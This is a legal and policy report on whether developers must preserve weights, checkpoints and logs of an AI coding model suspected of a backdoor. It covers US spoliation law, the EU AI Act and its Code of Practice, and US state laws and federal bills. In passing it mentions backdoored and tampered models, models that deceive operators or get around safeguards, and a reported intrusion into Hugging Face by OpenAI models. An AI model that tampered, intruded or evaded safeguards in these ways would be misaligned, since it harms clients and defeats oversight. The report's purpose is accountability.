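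The duty to preserve evidence can begin even if the engineer who suspects a backdoor isn't thinking about a lawsuit, because the test also covers what the company should have known. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, lists triggers that include a subpoena, a formal investigation order, and the point at which a company should have become aware of a potential claim. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, adds letters that make a claim or demand. A company therefore can't delay the duty just by not telling its lawyers about the suspected backdoor.

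Once the duty begins, the company must suspend routine deletion, put a litigation hold in place and keep one copy of anything relevant, especially from the "key players" in the dispute. It does not have to save every email and backup tape, which Scheindlin thought would cripple large companies. Companies can choose how to preserve the evidence. Scheindlin suggested, for example, combining saved backups with a mirror image of the computer system made on the day the duty begins, which is close to what engineers would now call a snapshot.

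### Rule 37(e), element by element

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic evidence. The current version took effect in December 2015. According to the drafting committee's official note, reproduced with the rule in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, the rule creates no new duty to preserve evidence. It relies on the common-law duty and does not apply to information that a party lost before that duty arose. *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a summary from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, gives the same reading.

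The rule applies only to electronically stored information, which almost certainly includes model weights. Rule 34, which governs requests for evidence, covers "data or data compilations" in any medium from which someone can obtain information, if necessary after translating it into a usable form. Weights are data on a disk, and although nobody can read them directly, an investigator can obtain information from them by running the model, just as someone can view a compressed video file by using a player. The conclusion about weights is an inference from Rule 34's wording, because the cases that Subject to Inquiry and Kilpatrick Townsend discuss concern prompts, outputs and logs. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, courts have applied the ordinary rules to AI prompts and outputs, which makes a special exemption for weights unlikely.

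A developer would gain little by arguing that weights are physical evidence. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, the 2015 amendment did not change the law on tangible objects. Before the amendment, several federal appeals courts had allowed juries to assume that missing evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the party had only been negligent.

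A judge applying the rule has to decide whether the party should have kept the information for this lawsuit, and breaking another retention requirement does not prove that it should have. The committee noted that retention statutes, regulations and company policies often serve purposes unrelated to the case. A client who pointed to one would therefore still have to show that the developer had reason to expect litigation.

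The information also has to be relevant. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times lost some logs from its own internal AI tool. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, an employee responsible for carrying out a litigation hold believed the system kept logs for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. The court held that the logs were irrelevant, so Rule 37(e) did not apply. A developer that made the same mistake with the coding model's logs could not expect the same result, because those logs would likely be relevant.

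If the duty covered the lost information, the judge considers whether the party took reasonable steps to keep it. The committee did not expect perfection. A flood or a cyberattack can destroy files that a party had sensibly stored. A party may also choose a cheaper way to preserve files if it works nearly as well. Routine deletion in good faith counts in a party's favour, but the party may have to suspend it when there is a prospect of litigation.

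Minerva26's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) describes how closely a court may examine those steps. Medtronic, a medical device company, moved an archive of more than a billion records to a new email system during a long-running lawsuit and lost some or all of the data of 20 employees. In April 2026 the court found the move reasonable because Medtronic had carried out a documented plan in good faith. But it faulted Medtronic for putting nine employees on the litigation hold too late or not at all. Medtronic had left out one of them, William Paul Harris, after confusing him with a Paul T. Harris.

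An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake with models. Even with a sound snapshot policy, it might copy the wrong version of a model with a similar name, or leave out the add-on it fine-tuned for a single client.

Even a party that carelessly loses information faces no consequence under the rule if it can restore the information or get it from somewhere else. Lost weights could be recovered from a host's copy or an old backup. A retrained model would not be an adequate replacement, because the client needs to show how the old weights behaved and the developer retrained them to change that behaviour.

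The nearest comparison may be *Hubbard v. Crow*, a dispute over a podcast. According to the National Law Review's *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (2025), the podcast's makers had edited a recording at the plaintiffs' request, and the defendant, Crow, sought sanctions because the plaintiffs had not produced the unedited version. The court refused because Crow had not shown that the original could not be recovered. A client in the coding case should therefore ask every host for the old weights before seeking sanctions.

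The developer might offer to rebuild the lost model by repeating its training with saved data and code. The rebuilt model could lack the original's fault, since most models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments did not consistently develop the same fault when retrained from different random starting conditions. An approximate copy would probably not satisfy a court either. Medtronic recovered 124,026 of one executive's roughly 189,000 missing emails by searching colleagues' mailboxes, but the court still treated the rest as lost. The court also held that witnesses' testimony could not replace the missing emails, and by the same reasoning an engineer's recollection of the model's behavior could not replace the model.

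When information is lost for good, the remedy depends on whether the loss hurt the other side or was intentional. If the loss caused prejudice, meaning it damaged the other party's ability to make its case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. The judge decides who has to prove prejudice, because it can be unfair to make a party prove the contents of a file it has never seen. The committee's examples of these measures include excluding specific evidence and letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. In the coding case, a judge might stop the developer from using tests of the retrained model to argue that the old one was safe.

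The severe measures require proof that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the evidence. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, calls the required state of mind specific intent. With that proof, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so (an adverse inference instruction), dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment, which decides the case for the other side without a trial.

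Scheindlin applied an older standard that allowed an adverse inference for ordinary negligence if the missing evidence would have helped the other side. Zubulake couldn't show that the missing evidence would have helped her, so UBS only had to pay for questioning some witnesses again. In 2015 the committee rejected the negligence standard for electronic information. It reasoned that someone who destroys a file to keep it out of court probably knows the file is damaging, whereas a file lost through carelessness might have helped either side.

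This makes sense for emails, which a company rarely has an urgent reason to delete. It works less well for a faulty model, because an honest engineer and a guilty one would both want to replace it quickly. Failing to copy the model first could suggest guilt, but a busy engineer might also forget. To prove intent, a client would need more evidence, such as a message in which a manager refused a colleague's proposal to take a snapshot. The Medtronic court found no intent even after years of mistakes, but it ordered the company to pay fees and allowed the other side to tell the jury about the missing emails.

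### A stricter rule in Delaware

State courts have their own rules, and Delaware's is harder on a party that loses evidence. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its Court of Chancery hears shareholders' claims against their directors. Shareholders who accused an AI company's chief executive of giving a model a secret loyalty might well sue there.

Under Delaware's version of Rule 37(e), recklessness is enough for a presumption or a default judgment. Laster (2024) applied it in *Goldstein v. Denner* to a hedge fund, Sarissa, whose founder, Alexander Denner, allegedly used inside information to buy shares in a company where he was a director. Denner received three litigation hold notices covering text messages and did nothing. He said he lost the texts when he upgraded his iPhone. The general counsel said his were lost after he dropped his phone in a swimming pool.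 The head trader had set his phone to delete texts after 30 days and never changed the setting.

Laster ruled that the court would presume at trial that the fund had traded on inside information. He also raised the standard of proof for rebutting this presumption from more likely than not to clear and convincing evidence. Sarissa should have imaged the phones, or copied their entire contents, and could have done so years earlier. The general counsel had instead searched Denner's phone himself, although some of the texts might have implicated him. An executive who decides what to save after a model compromise could have the same conflict of interest.

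A developer that ignored a hold and let its coding logs expire after 30 days would face a real risk of such a ruling in Delaware. To get the same ruling in federal court, its opponent would have to prove that the developer intended the logs to be lost.

### Destroying records to obstruct an investigation

The U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011), or section 1519 of title 18, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or conceal a record, document or tangible object with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The law also covers acts in "contemplation" of a federal matter, so it can apply before an investigation begins. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Congress passed the law in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

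*United States v. Kernell* (Cole, 2012) upheld a conviction on that basis. In September 2008, David Kernell, a student, got into vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin's email account by guessing the answers to its security questions. He posted the new password on an internet message board, then cleared his browsing history, uninstalled a browser and deleted pictures taken from the account. He wrote online that he had deleted files because he feared an investigation.

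Cole, a federal appeals judge, found it enough to uphold Kernell's conviction that he had foreseen an investigation and deleted the files to obstruct it. Cole did not accept that Kernell had known of an actual investigation, because the only warning had come from anonymous users of a message board full of false claims. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Confirms Conviction of Palin E-mail Hacker*, the court also declined to require a link between the deletion and a particular proceeding, as two lower courts had. McGuireWoods cites a ruling from another federal appeals court that likewise extends the crime to investigations that have not begun.

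The intent requirement protects repairs made in good faith. Cole agreed with an earlier ruling that the statute does not punish someone who routinely destroys documents after deciding in good faith that they are irrelevant. The developer's engineers could therefore retrain the coding model to protect the client without committing a crime, even if they knew that an investigation might follow. They could be prosecuted if they retrained it to stop investigators from finding the backdoor.

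Whether weights fall within section 1519 is a little less certain because of *Yates v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court overturned a commercial fisherman's conviction under the statute in 2015. John Yates had undersized red grouper thrown overboard after a federal inspection. Four justices held that a "tangible object" must be something people use to record or preserve information, and a fifth, Samuel Alito, agreed with the result on similar grounds. Kagan (2015), dissenting with three colleagues, argued that the phrase covers any physical object, including fish.

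Wiping a drive that holds a model's weights would meet the test that defeated the charge against Yates, because drives are made to store information. A defence lawyer might argue that the model is like the fish, a product under investigation that nobody made to keep records, but the drive's purpose makes that argument weak. Kernell's conviction also rested on deleted computer files, which the jury had to treat as records or documents. Training logs, prompt histories and access records are records in the ordinary sense, so a prosecutor who had trouble with the weights could still bring charges over the destruction of those.

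Section 1519 does not ordinarily apply to a lawsuit between two private parties, because a court is not a federal agency. Kagan pointed out that a neighbouring provision, section 1512(c)(1), covers tampering with evidence in such lawsuits and also carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Neither provision requires anyone to create a record or take a snapshot, and a company that lets its logs expire through indifference has not committed either crime.

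### The coding model on three dates

Suppose an engineer first suspects a compromise on day 0 and the developer deploys a retrained model on day 3. The client sends a letter demanding compensation on day 20, and a federal regulator announces an investigation on day 45. The developer has taken no snapshot and has left its 30-day log deletion running.

| Day | Event | Faulty weights | Oldest surviving log |
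|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First suspicion | In service | Day −30 |
| 3 | Retrained model goes live | Overwritten | Day −27 |
| 20 | Client's letter | Gone | Day −10 |
| 45 | Regulator's letter | Gone | Day 15 |

On day 0, it is unclear whether the developer has any duty. If one engineer has reported odd code as a possible fault, few judges would say that the company reasonably anticipated a lawsuit. That changes if the security team confirms that the model has been weakening the client's software and the lawyers start discussing what the client could claim. The duty begins somewhere between those points, and a judge would have to decide when, years later, while trying to ignore hindsight.

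If the duty to preserve has not begun by day 3, Rule 37(e) does not apply to retraining in good faith, even though the retraining destroys the best evidence in the case. If a judge later decides that the duty had begun, the developer could still defend the retraining because the client was in danger. It would have a much harder time defending its failure to keep a copy, since making one would have added half an hour to a three-day repair. The client could then ask for measures to cure the prejudice, but without proof of intent it could not get an adverse inference in federal court.

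By contrast, an employee who had planted the fault and deleted the upload records on day 1 for fear of the FBI could be guilty of a crime under the reasoning in *Kernell*, even though the FBI had never heard of the case. Prosecutors would have to prove why the employee deleted the records, which would probably be harder than in *Kernell*, where the defendant had explained himself online.

The client's letter on day 20 leaves little doubt that the civil duty applies. The developer must now keep the checkpoints, the training data, the prompt history, the staff access logs and the client's inference logs. About 13 days of logs from the faulty model remain, from day −10 to day 3. The developer faces no sanction for what it lost before the duty began, including the weights. But if it leaves the deletion schedule running, the last of the faulty model's logs will be deleted around day 33, and the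 client can seek a remedy for the loss unless it has its own copies.

If a regulator is the first outsider to write, no logs from the faulty model will be left by day 45. If the client has already written and the developer has obeyed the duty, the regulator can ask for the logs saved for the client, but these cover only that client. Once the regulator's letter arrives, nobody at the developer can plausibly deny knowing about the investigation, so deliberate deletion becomes very risky, though most of what an employee might want to delete is already gone by then.

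### Flexible rules with a late start

Spoliation law has the advantage of already being in force. A judge can apply it to weights, checkpoints or future kinds of record without waiting for a legislature to name them, and can consider the importance of the case and the cost of preservation when deciding what a party must keep. Judges can also order a party to preserve specific records, as one did for ChatGPT's logs in May 2025. The duty does not cover evidence outside a party's "possession, custody, or control", which can be a problem when a hosting provider holds the logs.

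For a compromised model, the more serious weakness is that the duty starts late. The developer often learns of the fault first, and the client can't threaten to sue over something it doesn't know about. A developer that expects the client never to find out can argue that it did not anticipate litigation. That argument is stronger when the backdoor is better hidden, which is also when an investigator would need the weights more. A developer that copies the weights early also creates evidence that might be used against it, while one that retrains at once, without thinking about lawsuits, is probably safe.

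Sanctions also do little for anyone outside the lawsuit. If a judge presumes that the lost weights contained a backdoor, the client may win damages. But no one can learn from that presumption who planted the backdoor, or whether the same person tampered with another client's model.

If the client settles, the developer can release the hold and resume deletion. Several employees in the Medtronic case had been under holds for other lawsuits. When those lawsuits ended, the company's two-year deletion policy resumed and erased emails that the next case needed. A developer could lose a compromised model's checkpoints in the same way.

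## What European Union law requires providers to keep

Article 73(6) of the European Union's AI Act restricts how a company may alter an AI system after a serious incident, whether or not anyone plans to sue. It covers only "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and it probably won't bind anyone until December 2027. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have duties under Article 55, but these concern documenting and reporting incidents.

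### What Article 73(6) prohibits

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate "without delay", and the investigation must include a risk assessment and "corrective action". The provider must also cooperate with the authorities. It must inform the competent authorities before it performs "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

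A provider must tell the authorities before it makes certain changes to a system, but summaries often omit the requirement to tell them first. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide on a website for software developers, tells companies to "avoid altering evidence in ways that could compromise later evaluation". Fixing a system requires altering it, so a general ban would conflict with the duty to take corrective action, which is in the same paragraph of the Act. It would also conflict with Article 20, under which a provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements.

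The rule may cover ordinary repairs, though this is less clear. It covers only an "investigation", which, read literally, excludes retraining a model to protect its users, but the same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes the wider view that repairs count. It would require notice before any change that could harm the assessment of the incident, such as updating software, changing configurations, overwriting training data or modifying log files. This would cover nearly every repair a developer might make to a compromised model.

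The Commission's reading makes more sense, because retraining destroys the same evidence regardless of what the engineer calls it. However, the guidance isn't binding, and a provider facing a fine would argue for the literal reading. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page, which still offered only the draft in May 2026.

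### What the rule leaves open

As worded, the restriction ends once the provider has informed the authorities, with no approval or waiting period required. The national regulator then has seven days to take "appropriate measures" under the EU's general product-safety rules, but these are mainly recalls, withdrawals and sales bans, which protect users but don't preserve evidence. A developer that can retrain a model in three days could notify the regulator, start retraining the same day and overwrite the old weights before the regulator replied. If the regulator asked for a copy before the weights were overwritten, a provider that refused would probably breach its duty to cooperate.

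Article 73 does not mention copies. There is a good argument that a provider that keeps a full snapshot can replace the model in service without giving notice, because the article restricts only changes that may affect a later evaluation, and investigators could still run the old model from the snapshot. The argument fails if the snapshot is incomplete, for instance if it omits the client's add-on or the documents the model was retrieving. A careful provider would both make the copy and give notice, though a provider that gives notice and keeps nothing also appears to comply.

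It is also unclear when the restriction begins. The paragraph opens with "Following the reporting of a serious incident", and the restriction appears in a sentence about the investigations that follow the report. A provider may have up to 15 days to report. If the restriction begins only with the report, a provider could retrain the system on day 3 and report on day 15 without breaching it. However, the Act requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the harm, so a provider that delayed on purpose would breach a different rule.

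The restriction also doesn't clearly stop logs from expiring. Editing a log file changes a record, but a company that leaves its normal deletion schedule running isn't investigating or altering the AI system.

The rule may also bind the wrong company. Suppose an electricity firm buys a high-risk control system from a supplier that built it on another developer's general-purpose model. Article 73(6) applies to the supplier as the provider of the high-risk system. It does not cover the model's developer, which can replace the weights behind the system overnight, unless the developer is also the system's provider. The supplier could ask for a contract term requiring the developer to keep old versions, but Article 73 does not require one.

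### Logs and documents for high-risk systems

Several record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems before anything goes wrong. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and data-protection law can change the period.

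Six months of logs is much better than the 30 days in the coding case. But even if an investigator arrived on the day of discovery, the logs might not reach back to the start of a slow attack like the nine-month one in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. They may also contain less than an investigator needs. For most systems, Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which a provider could arguably keep without saving the full text of every request and answer.

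Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. These include the technical documentation, the records of the provider's quality-management system and the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation covers where the training data came from and how the provider tested the system, which would help an investigator decide where to look. But the Act's list of its contents does not include the weights, so a provider could have all these documents after deleting the model.

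### Which rules apply in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

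It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the Act online, still gives a start date of 2 August 2026 on its *Article 73* page, though the page may predate the change. The date may not matter much, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems. If the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, Article 73 binds no one before then. A regulator could argue otherwise, but a company would have a strong defence.

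This delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces a Commission text. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

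| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | In effect now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Six months | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Six months | No |
| Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and compliance documents | Ten years | No |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Relevant information about serious incidents | None stated | Yes |
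| Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Companies that signed the Code | Documentation of incident information | Five years | Yes |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Companies that signed the Code | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | Ten years | Yes |

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities are advanced enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The provider must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Article 55 has no equivalent of the restriction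 on altering a system.

The details are in a voluntary code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these obligations. Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with Article 55, and the European Commission expects them to explain how they will.

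Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. The deadlines mostly match those in Article 73, and they run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
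| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Not listed separately |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for harm that is widespread across several member states. Under the Code, the company must update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the systemic risk, even if nobody has found out who caused the incident.

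According to one of the Code's recitals, information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. The Code addresses this by requiring more documentation in advance. Measure 9.4 requires companies to keep "documentation of all relevant information gathered" under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The required information includes the chain of events, the model involved, a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, and "a description of material available" that shows how the model was involved.

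The duty to keep documentation almost certainly doesn't cover the weights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could argue that faulty weights are relevant information and that the Code should be interpreted in line with its purpose of reducing systemic risk. But that reads a lot into the word "documentation". A company that described its faulty model carefully and then deleted it would appear to comply. The duty to analyse the root cause doesn't prevent this either, because companies need only report to the best of their knowledge and can record that information is missing.

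Elsewhere the Code treats deletion as a normal way to retire a model. Companies must protect a model's weights until they have published or "securely deleted" them, and nothing in that commitment requires them to wait for an investigation to finish before deleting the weights.

Some of the Code's other requirements would still help an investigator. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which could help investigators find a forgotten copy. They must check training data for signs of tampering. Before launch, they must give the AI Office a report that contains the system prompt. If someone later changed the prompt without permission, as happened twice with Grok, investigators could compare it with the AI Office's copy, provided the company had kept the report up to date.

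The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92, but this power is of little use if the provider has replaced the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The newsletter also describes an open letter complaining that the strictest obligations rest on companies' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

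### Whether sabotage without harm is a serious incident

Suppose the developer of the coding model has signed the Code and trained the model with enough computing power for Article 55 to apply. On day 0 the developer suspects a compromise, but nobody has yet exploited the client's weakened software.

This is probably not a serious incident. The Act's definition requires an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. The European Commission's draft guidance describes a malfunction as a system not performing as intended, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, so the coding model has malfunctioned. But the Commission also requires a causal link to harm and notes that the Act doesn't require reports of incidents that aren't serious. The guidance covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, but the same definition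 is the starting point for both.

The client might argue that the insecure software is itself damaged property. The draft guidance makes this difficult, because it treats damage as serious only if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. A payment system with one check missing can still take payments, so the client would have a better argument if it had to shut the system down and rebuild it.

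The developer may have to report anyway if somebody broke in. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "exfiltration" of weights, and the Code defines exfiltration broadly enough to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage. An outsider who opened the weights to tamper with them might therefore trigger a report without copying them. An attacker who poisoned public code and waited for the developer to collect it would not, because that attacker never accessed the weights. An employee with permission to edit the model would be a harder case. On day 0 the developer doesn't know which of these happened.

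The deadline may not cover even an outsider's break-in, because it applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, and in a break-in the model is the target. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

If there was no breach, the suspected sabotage looks more like what the Code calls a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, but it can oblige the developer to update its risk report if the old justification for releasing the model no longer holds. A backdoor in a model already in use would usually meet that test. The developer must finish the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, by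 which time the retrained model could have been running for weeks.

Suppose that on day 20 an attacker uses the weakness to steal the client's customer records, and the developer learns the same day that its model was involved. If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due by day 25. If the developer again took no snapshot and left log deletion running, only about eight days of the faulty model's logs remain by then. EU law didn't require it to keep more. The developer could truthfully write in the root-cause section of its later reports that it doesn't know why the model behaved as it did, because it no longer has the model.

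## What US state laws and federal bills require developers to keep

Under California law, a developer that repairs a compromised model must report the incident only if someone was injured or the danger was catastrophic, and even then it doesn't have to keep the old weights. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would require reports of many more incidents, and one would make developers keep audit files for years. But under either bill, a developer could overwrite the faulty model on the day it sent its report.

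### Three state laws about reporting

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define in much the same way.

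California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, tampering with them, stealing them, or losing control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

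The coding model that weakened one client's security checks hasn't injured anyone, so its developer would not have to report the incident in California. Even if thieves used the weakness to steal $500 million from the client, the developer would not have to report it, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion.

A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It need not identify a cause or list the surviving evidence.

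SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a document before publishing it to keep the redacted text for five years. This rule might preserve a paragraph about the company's security measures, but it wouldn't preserve weights, checkpoints or logs, because developers don't publish those.

New York came closer to an evidence rule with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. An investigator with such records could run the original tests on a suspect model and see whether the results had changed. Before the act took effect, the legislature agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul on amendments and rewrote it to resemble California's law, which has no such duty.

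These retention rules are narrow because state legislators wrote the laws to inform the public, so the laws focus on documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models that centres on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

A company could still use its framework to protect evidence. SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promised to copy the weights before any repair would therefore have to do it. But no company has to make that promise, and one that did could later drop it by revising the framework and publishing its reasons.

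### A report that courts could not use

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a national reporting rule in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have seven days to report a listed event once they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had occurred.

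The list is much broader than California's and does not require an injury. It includes a model trying to deceive its operators or get around safeguards, break-ins that reach the model's weights, and capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It also covers near misses, where luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm, for instance because a user lacked the skill to cause it.

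The coding model would probably qualify. Developers would have to report evidence that weights have been "exfiltrated or materially compromised", and a backdoor seems a clear example of a compromised model. The list also includes circumventing safeguards, which a model that quietly removes security checks seems to do. This second ground would matter if a developer argued that the quoted phrase doesn't apply because its paragraph is mostly about theft and nobody stole anything.

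The report must name any known or suspected attacker and method of attack, "to the extent known at the time of submission". This qualifier is sensible because a developer won't know everything after a week. But a developer that kept no copy of the weights could honestly report that it doesn't know the cause, as it could under the EU's Code of Practice. It would have to send further reports as it learned more, but without the weights it might never learn much.

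Moran's bill would also keep the report, and anything the company created solely to prepare it, from being used as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that sent it. The other side in a lawsuit could not demand these materials either. The government could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting rule. This kind of protection is meant to encourage companies to disclose more.

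Protecting the report makes the original evidence more important. Under Moran's bill, a developer can still be held liable if someone proves its liability with information obtained independently of the report. The weights and logs would qualify, because the developer created them to run its business, not to report to the Commerce Department. The bill doesn't require the developer to keep them. If the developer deletes them, the report may be the fullest surviving account of what happened to the client, and the client can't use it.

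The ban on using a report as evidence covers cases against the developer that submitted it, so a prosecutor might be able to use the report against an employee who planted the fault. The prosecutor would still want the upload records and access logs, since a company's written suspicion of an employee is weak proof.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers keep

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the injury condition, so any unauthorised access or change to a frontier model's weights would count. A developer would have 72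 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

As under the EU's Code, an intruder's edit to the coding model's weights clearly counts, but an edit by an employee with permission to train the model is a harder case. Whether poisoned public code counts is also doubtful, because the developer itself changes the weights in a training run it authorised. An unauthorised edit to a system prompt, like the two at xAI, would count only if it led to one of the other listed events.

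The July text has three retention rules, which apply to companies of different sizes. Any frontier developer that redacts a published document would have to keep the redacted material for at least five years, as in California.

Large developers (companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. They would have to keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is in use, plus five years. Read literally, this means any frontier model the company runs, so a company that stays in business could never discard an audit report.

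The third rule comes closest to requiring companies to preserve evidence. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. Both the company and the assessor would have to keep each assessment report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years. If the assessor prompted the model, the transcripts would surely count as supporting material. The weights might count too, since the findings are about them, though a company could argue that the report rests on the test results rather than the weights themselves.

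Even on the generous reading, the rule preserves only what an assessor examined. Assessments would take place at least every six months. If someone tampered with the coding model in February and the developer replaced it in April, assessments in January and July would both miss the tampered version.

Under most of the assessment rules, a developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The July text does not list the record-keeping rule among the provisions that carry this fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order can't restore deleted files. The assessor would face a more serious penalty than the developer, because it could lose its licence for failing to keep the same records.

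Two other powers might fill part of the gap. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, and each framework would have to cover the response to critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary could therefore require every framework to include a snapshot before remediation, and a large developer that skipped it could face the $1 million daily fine. This looks like the easiest way to create a preservation duty under the July text without amending it. It would depend on the Under Secretary choosing to write the rule and on a court agreeing that responding to an incident includes saving the evidence.

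The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders restricting the development or use of a model. An order might forbid a developer to alter the weights, since altering them is a form of development. But the Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, on the same scale of 50 people or $1 billion, and the coding model is far below that threshold. An order to stop using a dangerous model also would not prevent the company from deleting it.

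### The rules side by side

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill | Bill, since revised |
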